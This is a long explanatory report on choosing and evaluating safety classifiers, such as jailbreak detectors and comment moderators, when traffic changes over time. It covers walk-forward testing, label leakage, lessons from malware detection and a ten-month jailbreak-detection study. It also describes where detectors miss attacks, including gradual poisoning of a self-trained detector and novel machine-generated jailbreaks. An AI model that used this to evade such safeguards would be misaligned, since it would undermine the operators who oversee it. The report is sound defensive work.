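# Choosing safety classifiers by recent performance when the traffic changes

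## The choice and the terms needed to follow it

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The text may be a chatbot prompt, the chatbot's output, a whole conversation or a post on a public forum. Newspapers adopted these tools early. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) reports that Perspective, which the New York Times built with Alphabet, was already approving about a fifth of the paper's reader comments automatically when it launched in 2017. Companies that run language models now use classifiers to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. Retraining the language model itself is slow and expensive, which *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason to use a separate classifier that an operator can update far more often.

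An operator can usually choose among several classifiers, such as commercial models, open models, a model trained in-house, and an earlier version of that model. Each classifier, together with its threshold, is a candidate. The candidate in use is the incumbent, and one that might replace it is a challenger. The operator wants the candidate that will do best on traffic over the coming week or month, but can judge candidates only on past traffic.

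This report uses one invented example throughout. A service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. The operator has eight candidate classifiers and has set each one's threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless messages. The operator can pay for 2,000 labels a week, where a label is a human reviewer's verdict that a message is harmful or harmless.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

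The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of harmful items that a classifier fails to flag. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 0.5%.

If a candidate in the example has a miss rate of 10%, a day looks like this:

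| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The candidate wrongly flags only one harmless message in a hundred, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 31%. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it classifies correctly, is almost 99%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 99.5%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against using accuracy as the sole measure because, when most records are harmless, accuracy can be high even though much of the risk goes undetected.

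Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so precision measured on a test set will not hold on live traffic with a different base rate. The benchmark that Piet and colleagues built has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, about one jailbreak in six. The same candidate, with the same two error rates, would have a precision of about 95% on that mix. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested Polish safety classifiers on a more extreme benchmark, where 97% of the texts carry the label "crime". They note that a classifier that flagged only crime, and did so on every input, would score 0.910 on micro F1. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful items caught; "micro" means that the counts are pooled over all categories first.) They also found that thresholds fitted on that benchmark, which has almost no safe text, caused every safe input to be flagged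 as crime.

A fairer comparison fixes the false alarm rate and ranks candidates by their misses. Piet and colleagues do this at a false alarm rate of 1%, where PromptGuard, an off-the-shelf detector, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks and a detector trained on the first month of their data missed 2.0%. At those miss rates, the example service would let through 655 and 100 harmful messages a day. Even one percentage point of miss rate is 50 harmful messages a day. One point of false alarm rate is 9,950 wrongly flagged messages a day, so an operator has good reason to fix that rate before comparing anything else.

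### Three ways for the traffic to change

Distribution shift is any change over time in the data a classifier receives. Statisticians describe the data by the joint probability $p(x,y)$ of a message $x$ and its label $y$, and they sort shifts by which part of it changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out the usual types, which in moderation are covariate shift (a change in the messages), prior probability shift (a change in the share of messages that are harmful) and concept shift (a change in what "harmful" means).

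The **inputs** change when people begin to write different things but the rule for judging any given message stays the same. In the newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues studied, words such as "coronavirus" and "quarantine" appeared abruptly in 2020, and the targets of abuse change with the news in any year. This kind of change can alter how the candidates rank, because classifiers miss different kinds of message. Suppose candidate A misses 4% of role-play jailbreaks and 40% of jailbreaks hidden in encoded text, while candidate B misses 12% and 16%. If 90% of attacks are role-play and the rest are encoded, A misses 7.6% overall and B misses 12.4%. If the attacks are split evenly, A misses 22% and B misses 14%, although neither classifier has changed. B misses fewer than A once encoded text exceeds a quarter of the attacks.

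New harmless inputs can also raise the false alarm rate, and may do so for only some of the candidates. For example, a threshold that gave 1% false alarms last month may give 3% after a news event fills innocent messages with violent words.

**Harmful share.** Suppose a newspaper opens its comment pages to unregistered readers, and the abusive share doubles while the abuse itself reads much as before. In the pure form of this shift, messages within each class look the same as they did, so every candidate keeps its miss rate and its false alarm rate. What moves is the count of errors. If $\pi$ is the harmful share, $m_i$ and $a_i$ are candidate $i$'s miss and false alarm rates, and $c_m$ and $c_a$ are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm, the expected cost per message is

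$$\pi\, c_m\, m_i + (1-\pi)\, c_a\, a_i .$$

In the running example, $a_i$ is 1% for all eight candidates, so the second term is the same for all of them. The first term puts them in the same order for any $\pi$, so when $\pi$ changes, their scores move together and their ranking stays the same.

This holds only because the thresholds were matched. Suppose one classifier misses 5% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, while another misses 15% and wrongly flags 1%. If both kinds of error count equally, the second makes about half as many mistakes as the first when 0.5% of traffic is harmful, but the first makes fewer once the harmful share passes roughly 9%. Testing on a set with many harmful examples can therefore lead to the wrong choice for a service where harm is rare.

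**Meaning of "harmful".** The rule for what counts as harmful can change even when what readers write does not. Justen and colleagues give the examples of new hate speech regulations taking effect and a manager deciding to raise the bar for restricting comments. The ranking of classifiers may well change as a result, since a candidate that flags newly permitted material was right before and is now wrong. The results of Górski and colleagues offer weak evidence of this. Their classifier outperformed its rival, Sójka, on two public Polish test sets, but Sójka did better on a third, BAN-PL, whose labels record moderation decisions rather than the presence of harmful language. The test sets also contain different texts, so the definition of the label may explain only part of the reversal.

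The meaning of "harmful" is more settled in some domains than in others. Piet and colleagues assume that the label of a given prompt never changes, which is reasonable for all-purpose jailbreaks but less so for hate speech. Labels can also be open to dispute at a single point in time. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a new safety classifier, attributes a substantial share of the classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or doubtful benchmark labels. Such labels are a real problem, although developers have an interest in blaming them for their own classifiers' errors.

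Real changes in traffic rarely fit only one category. A new jailbreak that spreads through a forum, for example, changes both the wording and the number of attacks. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that even the formal definitions of input shift and share shift overlap unless one adds a further condition. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which once meant only ham but is now also a British insult. That could count as a change in inputs or a change in meaning. The distinction still helps the operator decide what to do with old labels. They remain correct when the inputs change, though they describe an outdated mix, but a change of rule makes some of them wrong, and somebody has to relabel those messages.

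At least one paper has tried to separate the effects for hate speech detection. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) found that, of the social media tasks it covered, hate speech detection lost the most performance when models were tested on data from a later period, and that the share of hateful posts had also changed. Equalising the label shares in the training sets reduced the advantage of training on data from the test period but did not eliminate it, so the change in shares explained only part of the apparent ageing.

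### Why a randomly split test set answers the wrong question

The standard way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the labelled data, train on one part and score on the rest. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) points out that this assumes every item, past or future, is an independent draw from the same distribution. The test score is then an unbiased estimate of performance after deployment. If the assumption fails, shuffling still gives the classifier training data from the same period as the test items, an advantage it won't have after deployment.

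Justen and colleagues measured the effect on 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. They trained one classifier on comments posted before the final eight months and another on an equal number drawn at random from the whole period. They tested both on the same comments from those eight months, so the difference between their scores can't be due to later comments being harder. The random split overstated how well a classifier would do on new comments. An operator has only past comments to train on, and the classifier trained that way scored clearly lower in the early months of the pandemic. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of changes over time in several fields, made a similar comparison and found large gaps on all its tasks.

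The exaggeration is unlikely to be the same for every candidate, and only a difference between them can distort the choice. A classifier trained in-house on the shuffled data gets the full benefit of the leak, while a commercial one whose training ended a year ago gets none, so a random split favours the in-house classifier.

Pooling causes a second problem, even when no model is being trained. A test set that mixes all dates favors the candidate with the best average past performance, but another candidate may be better now. Thomas and colleagues give an example from outside safety, in which models sorted scientific papers into subject categories by title. For each of 11 target years, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the best average over all earlier years among 19 models. But in 10 of those target years, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode performed best. They describe this as the worst failure of its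 kind in their analysis.

In a study closer to moderation, Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked 20 models on four undated hate speech benchmarks and again on Reddit posts dated from 2017 to 2022. The correlations between the undated rankings and the dated one ran from −0.15 to −0.28, but all the 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the results don't establish that good benchmark scores predict bad results later. The order showed no sign of carrying over to the Reddit posts, although the undated benchmarks agreed with one another moderately (0.36 on average). The Reddit posts also differ from the benchmarks in origin and style, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to time.

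### Many stale labels, few fresh ones

Scoring candidates only on recent traffic avoids relying on outdated messages, but it leaves far fewer labels to compare them with. The example service collects 2,000 labels a week, or 104,000 a year. If reviewers draw messages at random, about 520 of the year's labeled messages are harmful, but only about ten of this week's are. With ten harmful messages, each miss raises a candidate's measured miss rate by ten percentage points, and the true differences among eight decent candidates are probably smaller than that.

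Including older data makes the performance estimates steadier, but they may describe traffic that no longer exists. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) describes the general problem as having limited data from the present and abundant data from a past that may be very different. How far back to look depends on how fast the traffic is changing, which the operator does not know.

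### Assessing, detecting change and choosing

Three different tasks use the same recent labels, and it is easy to do one well and believe you have done another. Han and colleagues define two of them formally. Let $L_t(f)$ be the expected loss of classifier $f$ on the traffic of period $t$, where the loss is the penalty the operator sets for errors. *Assessment* means estimating $L_t(f)$ for one classifier. *Selection* means picking a classifier from several whose loss is close to the lowest among them. *Change detection* means determining whether the traffic, or a classifier's performance on it, has shifted.

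Selection is easier than assessment in one respect, because with two candidates it depends only on the paired gap, the difference between their losses on the same items. Han and colleagues prove that if the operator picks the candidate with the lower measured loss, the shortfall against the better one cannot exceed the error in the measured gap. If the pick is wrong, the measured gap was zero or had the wrong sign, so it was off by at least the size of the true gap, which is all that the operator loses. For example, if two miss rates measured at 8% and 10% are really 13% and 15%, both measurements are five points too low, but the operator still picks the better classifier.

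Change detection can raise an alarm when the best classifier is still the same, and it can miss a shift that changes which one is best. If the harmful share on the example service doubles to 1%, a candidate with a 10% miss rate goes from 14,450 flags a day to 18,900. That would set off any alarm on flag volume, but the ranking would not change. Candidate A, by contrast, fell behind when attackers moved to encoded text. Its daily flags would drop only about 5%, from 14,570 to 13,850, which a busy team could take for an ordinary fluctuation. Han and colleagues note that methods for finding change points also tend to assume that shifts happen at a few distinct moments, whereas their own approach allows some change in every period. Piet and colleagues saw gradual change in jailbreak detection, where a fixed detector got worse over months.

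Han and colleagues select a classifier for the current period, but an operator will use the chosen classifier on future messages. The operator therefore wants to minimize selection regret, which is how much worse the chosen candidate does in the next period than the one that turns out best. More accurate forecasts of each candidate's score do not necessarily reduce this regret. Thomas and colleagues split forecast errors into a part common to all models, which cannot affect their order, and a part specific to each. Using last month's score as the forecast, instead of the average of all earlier months, cut the typical error by 19.8%, but by only 3.3% once the common part was removed. Choosing by last month's score also found the best model less often than choosing by the long average. The study covered general language tasks and no safety classifiers, but errors shared by all candidates cannot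 change their order in moderation either.

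## Walk-forward testing and what it shows about safety classifiers

An operator who can't decide whether to choose a classifier by last month's scores or by a long average can test both methods on old traffic. They pick a past date, use each method to choose a classifier with only the data they had on that date, and check how each choice did over the following month. A walk-forward test repeats this at many dates, in order.

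### The procedure

1. Sort the labelled messages by arrival date and cut the history into periods, such as weeks or months.
2. Go to the end of an early period and call this date the cut. Train any in-house candidates, set every candidate's threshold and choose one candidate, using only data from before the cut.
3. Leave a gap before the cut as long as the label delay. If reviewers need a month to settle a label, ignore the labels on the last month's messages, because the operator would not have had them yet.
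4. Score the chosen candidate on the period just after the cut. Score the other candidates too, since selection regret depends on them.
5. Move the cut forward by one period and repeat until the data run out.

If $\hat f_t$ is the candidate chosen at cut $t$, and there are $T$ cuts, the average selection regret is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[L_{t+1}(\hat f_t)-\min_i L_{t+1}(f_i)\Big].$$

This number measures the selection rule as well as the classifiers, because the operator may have used several classifiers along the way. The rule covers everything the operator would do at a cut, including how far back to look, which errors to count and whether to retrain. If the operator makes any of these choices with hindsight, the test no longer shows what would have happened.

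Take two of the eight candidates in the example service. P is an in-house classifier that nobody retrains, and Q is a commercial one. Suppose that their miss rates, free of sampling noise, are as follows:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Q | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The operator tries two rules, choosing by the latest month's miss rate and choosing by the average of all earlier months, and scores them on months 3 to 6:

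| Rule | Choices in months 3–6 | Average miss rate | Average regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month, labels arrive at once | P, P, Q, Q | 10.25% | 0.25 |
| Latest month, labels arrive a month late | P, P, P, Q | 10.75% | 0.75 |
| Average of all earlier months, labels arrive a month late | P, P, P, P | 12% | 2 |

If labels arrive a month late, an operator who leaves out the gap will underestimate the miss rate by half a percentage point, or 25 harmful messages a day. The example favours recent scores because P gets steadily worse. If the two classifiers fluctuated around fixed levels, the long average would do better.

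Using Q throughout would also have given 10.25%. But at the end of month 2, P was missing 7% and Q was missing 10%, so an operator following either rule would have chosen P. A comparison of the two classifiers over months 3 to 6 correctly shows that Q was better in those months, but it relies on a choice that the operator had no reason to make at the time.

Walk-forward testing applies a principle the statistician Philip Dawid proposed in 1984, that a forecasting method should be judged only by the forecasts it made before each outcome was known. He called this approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Business and economic forecasters use a similar procedure called rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the date from which a forecast is made. A walk-forward test can still mislead an operator who tries many rules on the same history and keeps the best, a problem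 known as backtest overfitting.

### How much old data to train on

At each cut, the operator must choose the training data for any in-house candidate. An expanding training set includes all records up to the cut, while a rolling set keeps only the most recent period, such as the last six months. The expanding set preserves examples of attacks that have stopped appearing but may return. However, each round of training takes more computation than the last, which Piet and colleagues expect to become a problem for their detector if it runs for several years.

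Old data can also outweigh new data. *AURORA* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) studies Android malware detectors that receive a small batch of fresh labels every month. In one of its three datasets, the first year contains 57,740 apps, so a monthly batch of 50 adds about 0.1%, and four years of such batches add about 4%. On the hardest dataset, with 100 new labels a month, cutting the first year's data to 4,800 apps raised the F1 of a simple neural network from 57% to 75%. The same change made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

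That experiment thinned out the old data instead of dropping it by date, so it is only indirect evidence for a rolling set. But it suggests that keeping everything is a poor default when fresh labels are scarce. An operator who is unsure can enter both versions as separate candidates and compare them in the walk-forward test. The best length for the training set may differ from the best length for the evaluation window, so the two are separate choices.

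### What malware researchers found first

Malware researchers faced this problem years before language model safety researchers did. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) re-tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the data, splits it into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, Drebin reached an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

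Much of the gap arises because criminals release malware in families of closely related programs. Shuffling is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training set, which helps the detector recognise the others in the test set. In deployment, new families appear that the detector was not trained on. Jailbreaks and spam campaigns also come as many variants of one template, so a shuffled test should overstate a safety classifier's performance too.

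Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints on a fair test. Every training item must be older than every test item. The harmful and harmless test items must come from the same period. The share of harmful items in the test must be close to their share in live use.

Without the second constraint, a dataset could contain malicious apps only from 2013 and harmless ones only from 2015, and a detector could score well by identifying which apps use newer Android functions. A jailbreak detector tested on attacks from 2023 and ordinary chats from 2025 could likewise score well by detecting mentions of recent events.

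Violating the third constraint raised MaMaDroid's F1 score. The team trained it on a set with 90% malware and tested it in time order. Its F1 score was 0.30 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.96 on one with 90%. F1 rises with the share of malware because precision does. The "up to 99%" in the original MaMaDroid paper came from a set with 86% malware. Comparing miss rates at a fixed false alarm rate avoids most of this effect.

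To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a score called area under time. If $s_k$ is the detector's score in test period $k$ and there are $N$ periods, then

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}.$$

Area under time is close to a plain average of the scores from each period, with the first and last periods counted at half weight. Herzog and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason. Like any average, it doesn't show the order of the scores. A detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has an area under time of 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.7 every month. An operator who can switch again next month should prefer the detector that starts at 0.9, but an operator who must keep the same detector for a year might not.

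Among the real detectors, a neural network had the best area under time over 24 months (0.64), ahead of Drebin (0.58) and MaMaDroid (0.32), although Drebin did better in the first few months. MaMaDroid had the highest F1 score in the original papers, and Drebin and the network scored about the same in cross-validation on the shared dataset. Testing in time order therefore lowered the scores and changed which detector an operator would pick.

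The network lost its lead over Drebin in *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same study with 259,230 apps and a four-year test period. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 under cross-validation to 0.47 in time order, and the network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The extended study also used fewer features, so the longer test period may not be the only cause of the reversal. Both comparisons make a single cut, at the end of 2014, so each shows the ranking for only one test period. Moving the cut forward, as in step 5, would show how often the ranking changes.

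Comparisons of algorithms for intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, also disagree about which kind performs best. Le (2026) reviews such comparisons in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* and argues that differences in how the researchers ran their tests explain the disagreement better than differences between the algorithms. Le bases this on a review of studies that differ in many ways at once, not on an experiment.

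### Steady scores and reliable confidence

*Identifying Predictive Models Resistant to Concept Drift* (Wright, Satish and Wilhelm, 2015), a patent that the antivirus company Symantec filed in 2013, describes a procedure, similar to a walk-forward test, for choosing between versions of a malware detector. In its main example, analysts need about three months to settle whether a file is malicious, so the company tests each version on files that arrived between three and four months ago. It splits that period into intervals of a few days, scores each version on each interval, and favours the version whose accuracy varies least.

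The patent's procedure ranks a version with accuracies of 75%, 80% and 76% above one with 95%, 70% and 50%. Few people would object, since the steadier version also has the higher average, about 77% against 72%. But variance does not depend on the order of the scores, so a version that improved from 50% to 70% to 95% would have the same variance as the declining one. A version that scored 60% every time would have zero variance, despite its lower average. The procedure also does not score the chosen version on later files, so it remains a plausible guess that past steadiness leads to good results afterwards.

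Herzog and colleagues studied how steadily adaptive detectors perform. They tested four designs month by month on three datasets, with 50, 100, 200 or 400 new labels a month and five random seeds per run. No design was best throughout. On the hardest dataset, with 50 labels a month, a complex design called HCC had an F1 of 75%, while a simple neural network trained on the reduced first year had 69%. With 200 labels a month, the network had 81% and HCC had 78%. An operator who runs a walk-forward test with more labels than they will have in practice may therefore pick the wrong design.

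The team mainly asked whether the detectors' confidence could be trusted. Many operators send the least certain cases to human reviewers, which helps only if the classifier is less certain when it is wrong. On one dataset, about 40% of the most confident predictions from a design called CADE were wrong. The simple network and Drebin's linear method were generally better than the complex designs at giving their errors lower confidence than their correct predictions. But in one month, setting aside the least certain cases lowered the F1 of Drebin's method on the rest by about 40%.

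All of this evidence concerns Android apps. Its warnings about test design also apply to safety classifiers, because the same causes (copied attacks, unrealistic mixes, scarce labels) exist in moderation. The effects may differ in size, because code and language change in different ways and at different speeds.

### Leaks that survive a split by date

Sorting the data by date and training only on the earlier part removes the most obvious leak. Several others can remain.

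Thresholds are one way that data from the test period can leak into a test. Evaluators often report a miss rate "at a 1% false alarm rate", but they can hit exactly 1% only by setting the threshold on the harmless messages of the test period. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, and the false alarm rate then drifts. Herzog and colleagues measured a similar effect. Each month they set a confidence threshold using only earlier months, aiming to set aside a fixed number of uncertain apps. In one month, with a target of 400, a version of CADE set aside more than 1,500. On average the monthly count was off by between 30% and 171% of the target, depending on the detector and the dataset. An error of that size in the example service's false alarm rate could mean thousands of extra wrongly flagged messages a day. A walk-forward test should therefore fix each threshold at the cut and report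 both error rates afterwards.

Variants of one attack campaign can appear both before and after a cut, and a classifier that learned the template from the earlier traffic will recognise it later. Some of the credit for this is legitimate, since popular jailbreaks do recur in live traffic and an operator benefits from catching them. But it makes the overall miss rate a poor measure of how the classifier handles new attacks. It helps to group the harmful messages by campaign and report a separate miss rate for campaigns that first appeared after the cut. The grouping matters more when the dates are unreliable, for example when someone copied an old post into a newer archive.

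Pretrained models can leak future data into the test in a way that is harder to see. Most safety classifiers now start from a language model trained on much of the public internet. If that model's training text runs to the end of 2024, a test on jailbreaks from 2023 is not a test on the future, even if the classifier's fine-tuning stopped in early 2023, because the training text may include pages where people posted and discussed the same jailbreaks. The evaluator can restrict the test to traffic later than every candidate's training cut-off, but this shortens the usable history, and vendors do not always publish the cut-off date.

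A label's date can differ from the date of its item. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable. This gave them trustworthy labels, but a detector trained on all of 2014 and deployed in January 2015 could not have had settled verdicts on apps from the previous autumn. Their first constraint compares the dates of the apps and doesn't account for when the labels became available, so the procedure above also needs the gap in step 3. Similarly, if a reviewer corrected a label in June, a cut in March should use the uncorrected label.

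Many of these leaks disappear if the operator records scores as the traffic arrives. Symantec stores the verdict the version in use gave at the time, alongside the settled label that came months later, so it can score the incumbent without reconstructing anything. A challenger can build the same kind of record in shadow mode, where it runs on live traffic and nobody acts on its scores. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, run Uber's guardrail in shadow mode to find legitimate requests that it doesn't yet cover. Scores logged this way can't benefit from later training or tuning, but they don't exist for traffic that arrived before logging began.

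### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues ran the fullest time-ordered test of a safety classifier discussed in this report. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and combines jailbreaks from two public collections with ordinary prompts that people sent to a chatbot over the same months.

About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The site did not record how often people used each jailbreak, so the team simulated usage. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from a pool of 76 templates. Half the time they favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. They then attached a different harmful request to each. The other 900 or so come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team relabelled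 them by hand after finding many of the original labels wrong. They also removed 18 forum posts that matched a JailbreakChat template but were dated before its supposed first appearance.

The team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the first month and left it unchanged for the other nine. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They compared this with two versions that they retrained every week on all the data so far. One learned from human labels for every prompt. The other had human labels for the first month only, and after that the previous week's detector labelled each new week's prompts, and the team trained on those labels as if they were correct. Averaged over the test period, the results were:

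| Detector | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

On the example service, a miss rate of 4.2% would let through 210 harmful messages a day, and 0.3% would let through 15. Surprisingly, the detector's own labels did as well as human ones. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of change. Each week's jailbreaks looked enough like the previous week's that the old detector labelled nearly all of them correctly, and the new detector could learn the small differences.

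The method was fragile when the team gave it fewer human labels or less data to retrain on. With only one week of human labels at the start and a false alarm rate of 0.3%, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 4.5% when retrained every two months, the same as a detector that was never retrained. With the same week of labels and a 1% false alarm rate, the self-trained detector missed 2.5%, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by the detector that was never retrained. With a full month of human labels, the team tried to save money by retraining the detector only on the half of the data with its least certain predictions, which raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. The team ran each variation once. In the main comparison, which they ran ten times, the detector that was never retrained had a margin of error of two percentage points, so the smaller differences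 may be chance.

Two cheaper detectors give a clearer warning about choosing a classifier in isolation. One was TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size. The other kept the original language model frozen and trained only a final classification layer on top of it. At a 1% false alarm rate, they compare with the main detector as follows:

| Detector | Never retrained | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
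|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned Llama | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TinyLlama | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Frozen Llama with a trained final layer | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

With human labels every week, the three models perform almost equally well, and an operator could reasonably choose the cheapest. With self-training, however, the frozen model misses over twenty times as many jailbreaks as the fully fine-tuned one. A walk-forward test should therefore evaluate each classifier together with the operator's planned method of updating it.

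### How far the jailbreak results reach

Piet and colleagues tested ways of retraining a detector. They did not have an operator choose between detectors at each cut and score the choice, so they did not measure selection regret.

The data are from 2023, which is old for this field. The team also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector and do not adapt to it. This assumption matters a lot for self-training, because an attacker who learned that the detector trains on its own verdicts could try to shift them gradually, exploiting the method's reliance on slow, steady change. The dataset includes only reusable, human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message, and the team warns that longer conversations and one-off attacks may change in other ways.

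The dataset is also likely to make detection look easier than it is. The 3,000 jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times, and many templates appear on both sides of a cut. The harmful and harmless prompts cover the same months, as Pendlebury and colleagues require, but they come from different sources, so a detector could learn to recognise the style of a jailbreak website without learning much about harm. The underlying Llama model dates from 2024, so it may have been trained on text about these jailbreaks before the team fine-tuned it. That might have helped the detector that was never retrained as much as it helped the others, in which case the real decay would be faster than the team measured.

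The strictest false alarm rate, one in a thousand, amounts to only about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts over the ten months, or two a month. With so few cases, the exact miss rates at that threshold are less certain than they appear, but the gap between 4.2% and 0.3% is large enough to hold.

Any test that replays past traffic is also limited to the attacks that occurred in it. Piet and colleagues built another detector, called active monitoring, which judges a prompt by its effect on a language model instead of by its wording. On the 2023 data, at a 1% false alarm rate, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output and 18.5% of all attempts. Any selection rule based on those months would have selected the weekly retrained detector. They then tested both detectors on two kinds of machine-generated attack that do not occur in the dataset. Among the prompts that produced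 harmful output, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

An operator can supplement the walk-forward test with a set of unfamiliar attacks. How much weight this set deserves depends on how likely a sudden change is in the next period, which the operator has to judge because past data can't settle it.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) organises its test around new threats instead of calendar months. It evaluates a commercial guardrail that its developers update as threats appear. The developers built test sets for six new threats from live traffic, excluding the examples that start each update. They compared their guardrail with another adaptive system and with fixed open models from several developers, including Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. They also re-ran six public benchmarks after successive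 updates to see whether learning about new threats worsened performance on familiar ones, a check that any operator who retrains often could copy.

This design tests performance on new threats more directly than a monthly average does, and it uses real traffic, whereas Piet and colleagues had to simulate some of theirs. But it scores the guardrails by F1, and the developers added harmless cases by hand when live traffic supplied too few. The mix of harmful and harmless cases in each test set may therefore differ from the mix in actual use, and MaMaDroid's results showed that F1 can change a great deal with the mix alone. To choose a guardrail from such results, an operator would need the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, at a threshold set before each threat appeared.

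## Where recent labels come from and how the classifier in use biases them

A walk-forward test needs labels for recent messages. Operators get these labels from several sources, most of which cover only part of the traffic, and the classifier in use usually determines which part. This can bias the choice of classifier by raising the score of the classifier in use and lowering a challenger's, or the reverse. The case for these biases rests mainly on arithmetic and one company's account of its practice. The evidence on doing without labels comes mostly from experiments on safety classifiers, nearly all of which used artificial changes in traffic.

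### Audits, flags, reports and model judges

In a random audit, reviewers label messages drawn at random from all traffic, whether or not any classifier flagged them. The labels don't favour any candidate classifier, and they arrive as fast as the reviewers can work. But very few of the messages are harmful, about ten a week on the example service.

Reviewing the incumbent's flags finds many more harmful messages per review. At the example candidate's precision of 31%, 2,000 reviewed flags yield about 620 harmful messages. If an operator already reviews flags to release wrongly blocked messages, the labels come quickly and with little extra work. But they include none of the harmful messages that the incumbent missed.

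Some recent labels come from user reports. Readers can report an abusive post only if the incumbent let it through, so every correct report identifies a miss. Chatbot operators get less from this source because usually only the person who wrote a successful jailbreak sees it. Appeals come from people whose messages the incumbent blocked, so they reveal false alarms. A challenger in shadow mode doesn't block messages, so nobody appeals against its mistakes. Both sources depend on who chooses to complain, and an organised group can flood them. Pal and colleagues, who run Uber's guardrail, limit how many examples they take from any one source so that a single actor can't dominate the sample.

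Reports also arrive late, which distorts recent scores most. Suppose half of all reports arrive within a week and the rest over the following month. The latest week will then always show only about half of its eventual reported misses, so the classifier in use will seem to have just improved. The operator can avoid this by allowing the same reporting time for every week, for example by counting only the reports that arrived within seven days of each message.

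A stronger language model can act as a judge and label thousands of messages quickly, but its errors matter a great deal when harm is rare. If a judge mislabeled 1% of the harmless messages on the example service, those false positives would outnumber the truly harmful messages about two to one. Any candidate that made the same mistakes as the judge would have them scored as correct.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, show that the choice of labeller can change the result. They had GPT-5-Nano apply a written safety policy to two datasets, and it agreed with the human labels on 92% and 93% of the items. They used its labels to train a correction layer for three safety classifiers. Measured against GPT-5-Nano's labels, the layer improved all three classifiers on both datasets. Measured against the human labels, it made two of the six classifier-dataset combinations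 worse. On one dataset, the classifier WildGuard's agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose from 93.2% to 94.5%, while its agreement with the humans fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. Neither comparison is neutral, since the layer learned from GPT-5-Nano's labels and WildGuard had trained on some of the same data. Still, an operator deciding whether to adopt the corrected version would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which labels they used.

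Pal and colleagues check their judge's labels before using them. They give the judge the rules and the conversation but not the guardrail's verdict, which might bias it. The cases where the judge and guardrail disagree then go to an independent adjudicator, along with a sample of the cases where they agree. The sample is necessary because both models may miss the same attack, which would not show up as a disagreement.

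To calculate error rates from such a review, the operator has to weight agreements and disagreements differently. Suppose the judge labels 20,000 random messages and disagrees with the incumbent on 400. Adjudicators settle all 400 disagreements and 600 of the 19,600 agreements. Each agreement they check represents about 33 messages, so one that both the judge and the incumbent missed should count as about 33 misses. Pooling the 1,000 labels without weights would count it as one miss.

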